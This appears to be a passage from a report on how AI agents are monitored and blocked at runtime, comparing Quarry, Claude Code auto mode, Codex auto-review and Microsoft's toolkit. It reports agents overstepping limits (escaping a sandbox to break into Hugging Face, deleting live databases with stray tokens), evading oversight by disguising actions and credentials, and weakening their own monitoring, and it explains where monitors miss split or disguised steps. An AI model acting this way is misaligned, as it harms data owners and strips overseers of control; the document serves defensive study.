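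One Quarry rule concerns stolen passwords. An agent may read a file of credentials or send a request to an outside server, but Quarry raises an alert if the agent sends a request within four steps after reading the file. Quarry turns each rule into a finite state machine, a simple program that tracks how far a sequence has got. For this rule, the machine starts in a state meaning "nothing yet", moves to "secret read" when the agent opens the file, and raises the alert if an outside request follows within the four steps.

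Unlike a list of forbidden actions, such a rule takes order into account, but its usefulness depends on how well it defines a suspicious order. Suppose the deployer wrote a similar rule for the customer table. In the quarterly-report task, the agent fetches the page of industry figures straight after querying the table, so the rule would flag a harmless web request before the agent had written any email. A shorter window would miss slower leaks, and a longer one would flag more harmless requests.

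Quarry can also use statistical classifiers and language models inside its rules. A rule might use a model to detect hidden instructions in an image, then use exact matching to check what the agent did next. Antipov writes in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (2026) that each alert includes the operations that triggered it, so a person can check the reasoning. Quarry doesn't block anything itself, so other software has to act on its findings. Cisco already uses Quarry in a commercial product, Cisco AI Defense.

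Because the code is open, a deployer who runs agents on private servers can use the same rules as a large platform. This weakens the argument that only a platform can do this kind of detection, although the deployer still has to keep usable logs and find someone to read the alerts.

Cisco's main example is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During tests, AI agents got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face's working systems, in an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days. Specialists later reconstructed some 17,600 actions, most of which looked like ordinary operations. Antipov reports that Cisco hasn't run Quarry on the real logs. Cisco's staff instead used the published timeline to work out where rules could have fired, which is much easier when the course of the attack is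 already known.

### Does reading the whole run catch more?

A fair test would give one monitor each step separately and another the whole sequence from the same runs, then compare how many leaks each caught at the same false positive rate. There is good reason to expect these tools to catch more leaks by reading whole sequences, but Google's overview contains no detection or error rates, and Cisco's reconstruction can't provide them.

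Giving a monitor more of the record to read may not help. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths of thousands of steps, and a language model reading one may overlook the two steps that matter. A longer record also contains more text that an attacker could have written to mislead the monitor.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reviews several earlier monitors that read the sequence of tool names, inputs and results. One of them, TRACE, sorts through a long run, inspects the suspicious parts and then reaches a verdict. Its developers tested it on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent may be secretly pursuing a harmful aim. ChainWatch uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring an unseen condition from visible events, to estimate from tool calls how far an attack has progressed through six stages.

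A monitor can also detect harm too late to prevent it. If it recognises the leak only after reading the complete run, the customer table has already been sent, yet an ordinary accuracy score would count this as a success. StepShield, another project in the review, therefore scores monitors on when they detect harm. In the quarterly-report task, the useful time to detect the leak is after the model has requested the email and before the runtime sends it.

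No one had paired any of these monitors with a record of the requests programs made to the operating system in the same sessions, which could reveal a leak hidden inside a script. The same paper set out to compare the two kinds of evidence on the same runs, which it says had not been possible before.

Some empirical evidence supports simple rules. *Agent Safety* examined benchmarks for agents and found that fixed, symbolic rules could enforce 74% of the policy requirements the benchmarks specified. In tests on three benchmarks, the rules improved safety without making the agents less useful. But 85% of the benchmarks examined had no concrete policies and relied on vague goals or common sense. Many real deployers may be in the same position, and neither a rule engine nor a path score can do much with such vague guidance.

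### When the steps are divided

So far the query and the email have been in one run. Someone who wants to avoid attention can split them across sessions, accounts or different companies' products, so that no single path contains the leak.

If one session reads the customer table and saves a file, and a later session emails that file, the later path contains no sensitive read. The leak policy gives that path a score of 0 unless the file kept its label or the shared record connects the two sessions. Kaptein and colleagues designed the shared record partly for this problem, and a deployer or platform that keeps one has a reasonable chance of linking sessions within a single organisation. But Kyvvu's version may miss violations when many agents run at once, because updates take time to reach every part of the system. Detection is harder with a tool that judges one session at a time, because each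 may look normal.

Harmful steps are harder to recognise when they are split across accounts, because the observer doesn't know which sessions belong together. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 sessions a day, about ten sessions contained both steps and needed examining. If the export and the email can come from different accounts, the 100 exports and 1,000 emails make 100,000 possible pairs, nearly all of them coincidences. The platform needs something else to connect them, such as the same file, the same payment card or unusually similar instructions.

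Even that evidence is split across companies. One platform has a record of a customer exporting a table, another has a record of a customer emailing a file, and both events are far too common to investigate. A model developer that serves both platforms may receive both conversations, but it can't easily tell that they come from the same person. Kaptein and colleagues' framework covers only a single organisation, and they leave questions of trust, liability and information sharing between organisations to later research. Companies could in principle send each other reports about suspicious customers, as banks sometimes do.

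Some sources of harm are more likely than others to spread harmful steps over several runs or accounts. An overeager agent has no reason to spread its mistake over several accounts, so a monitor that reads one run has a good chance of seeing all of it. A hijacked agent's harmful steps will often fall within one run too, although an injected instruction could stay in its memory and take effect later. A model with a goal of its own might leave something for a later run to use, like the copied access key, and a record that links one customer's runs could help detect this. A criminal customer is the most likely to divide the work deliberately, and can choose the accounts and companies so that each observer sees only a harmless-looking part.

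## How well can the runtime block an action before it happens?

The runtime could block an email with the customer table attached, which would prevent the leak and let the agent continue the rest of the job. It can also pause the run until a person decides whether to send the email, or end the run.

The model developer and the deployer can also stop an agent, though less precisely. The developer can refuse a request, which leaves the agent without a next step. It can also close the account, but an agent on an outside platform usually runs under the platform's account, so closing it would cut off all the platform's other customers. The deployer can revoke the agent's credentials. This works whichever runtime the agent uses, and even against a script that the runtime can't inspect, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

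| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime refuses a call | One action, before it happens | The agent may try another route |
| Runtime pauses or ends the run | All further steps in that run | Half-finished work, and a user who can start again |
| Developer refuses a request | The next step from that model | A switch to another company's model |
| Developer closes the account | All use of the model through that account | A new account, or an open model |
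| Deployer revokes credentials | Further access to the deployer's systems | Data the agent has already copied |

A deployer that stole a company's database password won't revoke it. The company could, but it may not know that someone else is using the password.

Blocking individual calls helps only if the software can tell which ones to block. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from Claude Code's auto mode.

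### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a setting in which a second model, the classifier, makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode. An action goes through up to four steps:

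1. Fixed rules let some actions pass at once. These include reading files and any narrow type of command that the user has marked as safe. Auto mode suspends rules that would let almost anything through, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also pass, because the user can review them afterwards.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services. It gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
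4. If the answer is yes, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

Most actions pass the fast filter, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only on the few that don't. In the quarterly-report task, the query, the script and the email would all normally reach the classifier.

After a block, the agent receives a notice and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic wrote that a run with no user present would end at this point. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the agent keeps working in such a run, although the blocked action still doesn't run. An unattended agent can therefore keep looking for a way around the block.

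Subagents need extra checks. Inside a subagent, the parent agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so "email the customer table to this address" would look like an authorised request. The classifier therefore examines the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare it with what the analyst asked for. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual steps. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history in case a web page hijacked it, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

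### Why the classifier ignores the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's own prose, because an agent could write "the user implicitly approved this earlier" and influence the decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, because an attacker's text usually enters through them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injected instruction.

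Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it do worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Without the results, the classifier can't distinguish an address the agent found in a trusted source from one planted by an attacker. Suppose the analyst wrote "send it to the accountants" without giving an address. The agent might have found the address in last quarter's report or in hidden text on the web page, and the classifier would receive the same email call in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation and sets the default rules to lean towards blocking. One rule blocks the agent from sending sensitive details to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. The analyst might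 have to give the accountants' address and say what to send before the agent could send an ordinary report.

Auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning, so it might also catch a model that hides a goal of its own, if the resulting action breaks a rule. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, and had real examples of both.

The runtime offers little protection against a criminal user, because it treats the user's request as authorisation. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, are supposed to stay blocked even if the user asks for them, but the user can get around this by switching to another mode or typing the command by hand. A company hosting the runtime could make such a rule compulsory for its customers, but the maker of software that runs on someone's laptop can't really do so.

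### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It used employees' ordinary tool calls to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. To measure how often the classifier allowed actions it should have blocked, Anthropic used overeager actions from real sessions and a larger set of synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Number | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
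|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the real overeager actions that the fast filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

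The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from so few actions. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52. A standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion is Wilson's formula:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for the share of overeager actions the classifier misses is about 9% to 30%.

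The interval accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set contains no dangerous action that everybody overlooked. The sessions also all came from Anthropic's own staff, who probably use the product differently from a finance department. The leak test has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it measures only how the classifier handles invented attacks.

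### Ten million calls

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose agents make 10 million tool calls and 100 of them are dangerous. The 100 is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable rate. About 40,000 harmless calls would be wrongly flagged.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
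| Dangerous calls blocked | About 93 | About 83 |
| Dangerous calls allowed | About 7 | About 17 |
| Harmless calls blocked | About 850,000 | About 40,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 480 |

Because the 17% is uncertain, the classifier could block anywhere from 70 to 91 of the 100 dangerous calls. If 10,000 calls were dangerous instead, it would block about 8,300 of them, and roughly one in six of all its blocks would be correct.

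If a person spent two minutes reviewing each block, 40,000 false alarms would take more than 1,300 hours. Auto mode mostly avoids this because a blocked agent tries something else, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Blocking can therefore work at error rates that would overwhelm a team of investigators. But a platform couldn't treat a block as evidence against a customer, because nearly all the blocked customers would be innocent.

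False alarms also add up over long runs. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless calls. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The classifier may be useful, but false alarms alone would produce the same figure if a typical session contained around 26 calls.

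### Would a person do better?

A 17% miss rate looks less poor when compared with how people handle the same prompts. Someone who has to approve dozens of commands a day stops reading them carefully, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in March and 97% in August. Most of those commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude showed them, but they may have done so out of dislike rather than because the plans were dangerous.

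Users also find ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python".

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown:

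| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had checked everything that auto mode allowed, the number of commands caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Their performance also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about an engineer protecting a live database, because the testers had no code of their own at stake. They knew someone was evaluating them, which should if anything have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study measured. The study also used plainly dangerous commands, whereas the hard cases in March depended on whether the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes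 changes to live systems.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a working company database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

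These sessions are real, but users chose their own mode. People who prefer manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems, which would raise their figure even if auto mode made no difference. The flagging could also distort the comparison, because an auto mode session flagged for an action the classifier then blocked counts as flagged and harmless, which lowers the auto mode percentage. A fair test would assign sessions to the two modes at random.

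Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but some of that improvement could have come from fixing the particular attacks Anthropic had seen. Among the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. The test can't establish the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses.

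Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had very little left to stop. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security, wants more independent confirmation.

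*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why a low attack success rate can't show how strict a check is. In one example, an agent reads a landlord's notice and updates the user's rent payment. The notice also contains hidden instructions to redirect a different payment to the attacker, using the same tool. If the model ignores them, the attack fails, and nobody learns whether the check would have allowed the payment. A later attack, or one on a more easily fooled model, might succeed.

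Sharma and colleagues therefore present such calls directly to the check, whether or not any model would make them. They tested five defences this way, including auto mode, and found large differences in how many unnecessary actions each would allow. Strictness and usefulness evidently need to be measured separately, because two of the five allowed almost the same amount of unnecessary action, weighted by potential harm, but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of legitimate tasks completed.

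Anthropic designed or commissioned all of the August tests and published the results to explain why it was changing its default. The outside testers make the evidence stronger than a purely internal trial would, but Anthropic still chose what to test and report.

### What did the user authorise?

Tests run outside Anthropic on deliberately difficult tasks gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. For example, the agent might have to cancel jobs or delete old files without knowing exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope.

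Part of the problem was the rule that lets file edits in the project folder pass without being checked by the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, for example, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. Even among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of harmless ones.

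In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same requests to test newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

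None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The decisions also varied between attempts. When run three times on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, then 10, then 16.

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that nobody had stated, so these rates are not as bad as they look. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files connected with certain tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned ownership, so the check had no way to apply that limit.

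Adding one sentence about the permitted scope reduced the checks' miss rate from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents themselves received this sentence and repeated the tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

More powerful models weren't a substitute for that sentence. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Giving the checks more information about the files didn't reliably help either until the scope was explicit, because knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if there is a rule about colleagues' files.

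A runtime can enforce a limit fairly well once someone has stated it, but usually only the deployer or the user can do that. Some deployers already do. Vorwerck describes a platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people. With that setting, the analyst's report would wait for a person to approve it, however confident the classifier was.

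### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's version relies more on the sandbox. Codex needs approval only for actions outside set limits, so it can, for example, freely edit files in a chosen folder. A separate Codex agent, called auto-review, decides on approval requests instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven, after which the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

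This seems much less intrusive than auto mode, but the two companies' figures aren't comparable, because the sandbox removes most decisions before review begins. OpenAI also measured the reviewer's 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved. People approve requests readily, so the reviewer's agreement with them isn't strong evidence that the requests were safe.

On artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running malicious code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The injection figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also counted deletions and data tampering, although the company considered many of the extra misses too minor to matter.

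According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads tool results and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It could therefore check whether the accountants' address came from last quarter's report or from the web page, which auto mode's classifier can't do. This access also lets an attacker's text reach the reviewer, and OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands.

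In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic paid for this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of auto-review.

OpenAI doesn't present auto-review as protection against a scheming model. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. The limits of the sandbox therefore matter as much as the reviewer. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox that allows connections to expected internet addresses, blocks some others and asks for approval for unfamiliar ones. If a script written by an agent in this sandbox tried to send the customer table to an unknown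 server, the connection would fail or go to review, even if nobody had read the script.

### Microsoft's fixed rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a language model to judge actions. In April, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presented an open-source alternative that relies mainly on fixed rules. Deployers can add it to agents built with most popular frameworks, so they don't need a hosted platform. The toolkit intercepts each action, checks it against the deployer's rules and usually returns a decision in under 0.1 milliseconds. It also includes a kill switch for ending a run.

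mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives examples of such rules for Microsoft, including a limit of 100 calls a minute and a requirement that two people approve any deletion. An optional classifier can look for dangerous intentions that the rules don't describe. If a series of actions fails partway through, the toolkit can run others to undo the earlier steps, although this wouldn't help with an email that has already gone out.

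Fixed rules give the same answer every time, unlike the classifier, whose answers varied for the same 24 actions. But someone has to write them. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the rules miss harmful combinations of permitted actions, and that the toolkit doesn't detect injected instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning. The April announcement had claimed that the toolkit addressed all ten agent risks on a list from OWASP, a software security organisation, including attacks that change an agent's goal.

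In June, Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for rules that can apply at eight points in a run, including before and after each tool call. The runtime can now send the rules a record of what the agent has done so far, so a rule can depend on earlier steps, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend. Microsoft's example is a simple rule that stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company. This rule would also block legitimate emails, such as a quarterly report to outside accountants, unless the deployer added an exception.

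A check outside the agent's process gives stronger assurance than one inside it, because code the agent runs can't simply switch off the outside check. By default, the toolkit runs as part of the agent's application, but the deployer can separate them, for example by running the rule engine in its own container, as mosiddi describes.

Setup mistakes can also leave an agent unprotected. According to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, a rule that refers to a tool by its usual name can fail to apply if the tool is registered under an unexpected name. If a developer installs the toolkit but loads no rules, it allows every action, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

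## What has monitoring by runtime operators caught and missed?

Testing a monitor with invented attacks can expose its weaknesses, but it can't show how often the monitor finds anything in ordinary work. OpenAI has released some figures on this from its internal use of agents, where it trains the models, runs the agents and employs their users.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming by a model.

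The monitor, a GPT-5.4 model, read each conversation after it ended, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, so it couldn't stop harmful actions during the conversation. It gave each problem a category and a severity within 30 minutes and passed suspicious cases to people. A thousand alerts over five months is about seven a day, so a small team could look at all of them.

In one case, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. It disguised what it was doing and divided the work into steps that looked harmless individually and made sense only together. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

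How much did the monitor miss? OpenAI said it couldn't yet measure the false negative rate on real traffic with confidence. The nearest thing to a check is that the monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported on their own. How reassuring that is depends on how many cases there were. If employees reported $n$ cases and the monitor caught them all, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

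$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten cases this is 26%, and for 100 cases it is 3%. Tarre gives no number. The calculation also assumes that the cases people noticed resemble the ones nobody noticed, and they probably don't, since people tend to notice conspicuous failures. In a separate test, where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, OpenAI's monitor made no mistakes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

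An outside platform couldn't simply copy the system, because it wouldn't normally have the agent's full reasoning to read.

### What OpenAI has found since March

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures by a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited number of employees monitored access to the model, and it misbehaved in ways that the tests before release hadn't revealed.

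On one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed those instead, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries. Nobody was badly hurt, because the model had leaked a technique for training small models. Closing the page quickly would have been no more effective at containing a leak of customer data.

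In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past the scanner. Its reasoning and its messages to the user described this plainly. Anyone reading those messages could have caught it, but auto mode's classifier doesn't read them and would have had to recognise the problem from the commands alone.

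OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions. OpenAI gave no counts, but judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the agent was able to kill on its machine. Only a timeout stopped it, though the low rating may be justified because the damage would have stayed on one machine.

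The most serious miss on record happened that same month, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's later report on what it knew beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

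The software worked in June, but people misjudged what it had found, so a lower false negative rate wouldn't have helped. OpenAI was the developer, runtime operator and deployer, so it also didn't need another company's permission or data to end the test.

The scale of the incident supports one argument for monitoring at the runtime. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A monitor that judged one agent at a time would have had evidence of only a small part of this activity, while the company running all the agents could in principle have linked their actions.

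OpenAI ran the test with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. It concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but OpenAI made this judgement already knowing the outcome, as Cisco did in its reconstruction of the same attack. The March figures also covered standard internal use of coding agents, whereas this incident happened in a test environment. An operator that monitors nearly all of its everyday traffic can therefore still have its worst incident outside that coverage.

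By October, outside testers at METR had found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's everyday monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Agents had also weakened the monitoring in two cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the patches. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't rate the two incidents among its most severe.

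METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% was unmonitored. The figures may cover different traffic, since OpenAI's was about coding agents, but the gap is a good reason to let outsiders check such numbers.

OpenAI has since described a system with more layers in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published at the end of October. The layers are activation probes, a model that reviews runs, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. Only someone running the model can use them, so they are another layer that a platform buying model calls from OpenAI can't add.

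### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Anthropic has described three cases in which auto mode blocked an action by an agent working for its own employees.

When one agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. The agent with the quarterly report could do something similar if the accountants' mail server rejected a large attachment.

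In a long session, another agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small computing units that each run part of a larger job. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked both agents' actions before anything ran.

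All three look like overeager actions, with no attacker and no sign of a hidden goal. In each, a check could find the problem by comparing one action with what the user had asked for, without connecting a series of harmless steps. They are good evidence for checking actions before they run, but not much evidence about harm that builds up slowly.

Anthropic chose these examples and didn't say how many others there were. It also can't be sure what would have happened without the block. For example, an engineer might have noticed the queued deletions and cancelled them. Still, auto mode acted in time, which OpenAI's review of finished sessions couldn't have done. But auto mode was working in a company that knows which of its drives and code repositories are private. A platform serving thousands of customers would have to get that information from each of them.

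### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to run their operations. In April 2026, an AI agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database that those businesses depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported the loss that month, but its summary wrongly said that Anthropic operated Cursor. The mistake matters here because the company that trained the model and the company that made the runtime had different chances to prevent the deletion.

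Airia's *Beyond Content Guardrails* gives a detailed account, though Airia sells runtime checks for agents and uses the story to advertise them. By that account, the events went as follows:

1. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the company's systems.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. It didn't stop to ask for help.
3. It found an API token, a key that lets software act on an account, in an unrelated file. The token had broad permissions.
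4. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The command deleted the production volume, the storage that held the data.
5. The backups disappeared as well, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

The newest clean copy was three months old, and the rental businesses couldn't process customers for the next thirty hours. Wicho (2026), writing in *Cruce de cables* about what appears to be the same incident, says the data loss was temporary and calls the cloud set-up questionable. Airia doesn't mention a recovery.

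Afterwards the agent wrote an apology that included the words "I guessed instead of verifying." A model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though news reports emphasised the apology. The sequence of file, token and command is better evidence, and it fits an overeager action. Nobody had injected instructions, and the user only wanted a working test system.

Each of the four companies could have done something different:

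| Company | What it could have done | What it would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Train the model to stop and ask when credentials fail | That the token was meant for something else |
| Cursor's maker, which supplied the runtime | Hold the deletion until a person approved it | That the command was destructive |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Keep the token away from the agent, limit what it could do, and store a backup elsewhere | That the token existed and how much it allowed |
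| Railway, the cloud provider | Delay the deletion, ask for confirmation, and keep backups on separate storage | Nothing about the agent |

Nine seconds is too short for a person to respond to an alert, so only an automatic block or pause could have stopped the command. The runtime was well placed to apply one because it received the task, then the file containing the token, then the deletion command, which couldn't run without the runtime. A simple rule requiring a person to approve any deletion on an outside service would probably have been enough. But Cursor often runs on a programmer's own computer, where the customer may be able to switch such approvals off.

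If Cursor was sending its requests to Anthropic's own interface, Anthropic would have received most of the same text. It would have struggled to tell from the text alone whether a volume was live or disposable, since programmers often delete test volumes. Anthropic had a better opportunity earlier, when it trained the model. Training it to stop when its credentials don't work would have prevented this loss and required no information about Railway.

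PocketOS and Railway could have protected the data without detecting the agent's behaviour. If the token had worked only on the test system, the command would have failed. If Railway had held deleted volumes for a few days, PocketOS could have asked for its data back that afternoon. Such a delay also protects against engineers' mistakes and stolen tokens, and it works with any agent or runtime.

That makes PocketOS a weaker argument for runtime monitoring than Airia suggests. The runtime could have stopped the command, but so could ordinary care with keys, and backups would have made the deletion a minor problem. Of the four, I would probably blame the backups first, but only the runtime and the model developer had the information to notice that a test task had turned into deleting live data.

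Similar losses have happened under other arrangements. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, so using the model developer's own runtime does not guarantee protection. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. In both cases, as at PocketOS, the damage became obvious almost immediately, which is partly why they were reported.

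### What third-party platforms have shown

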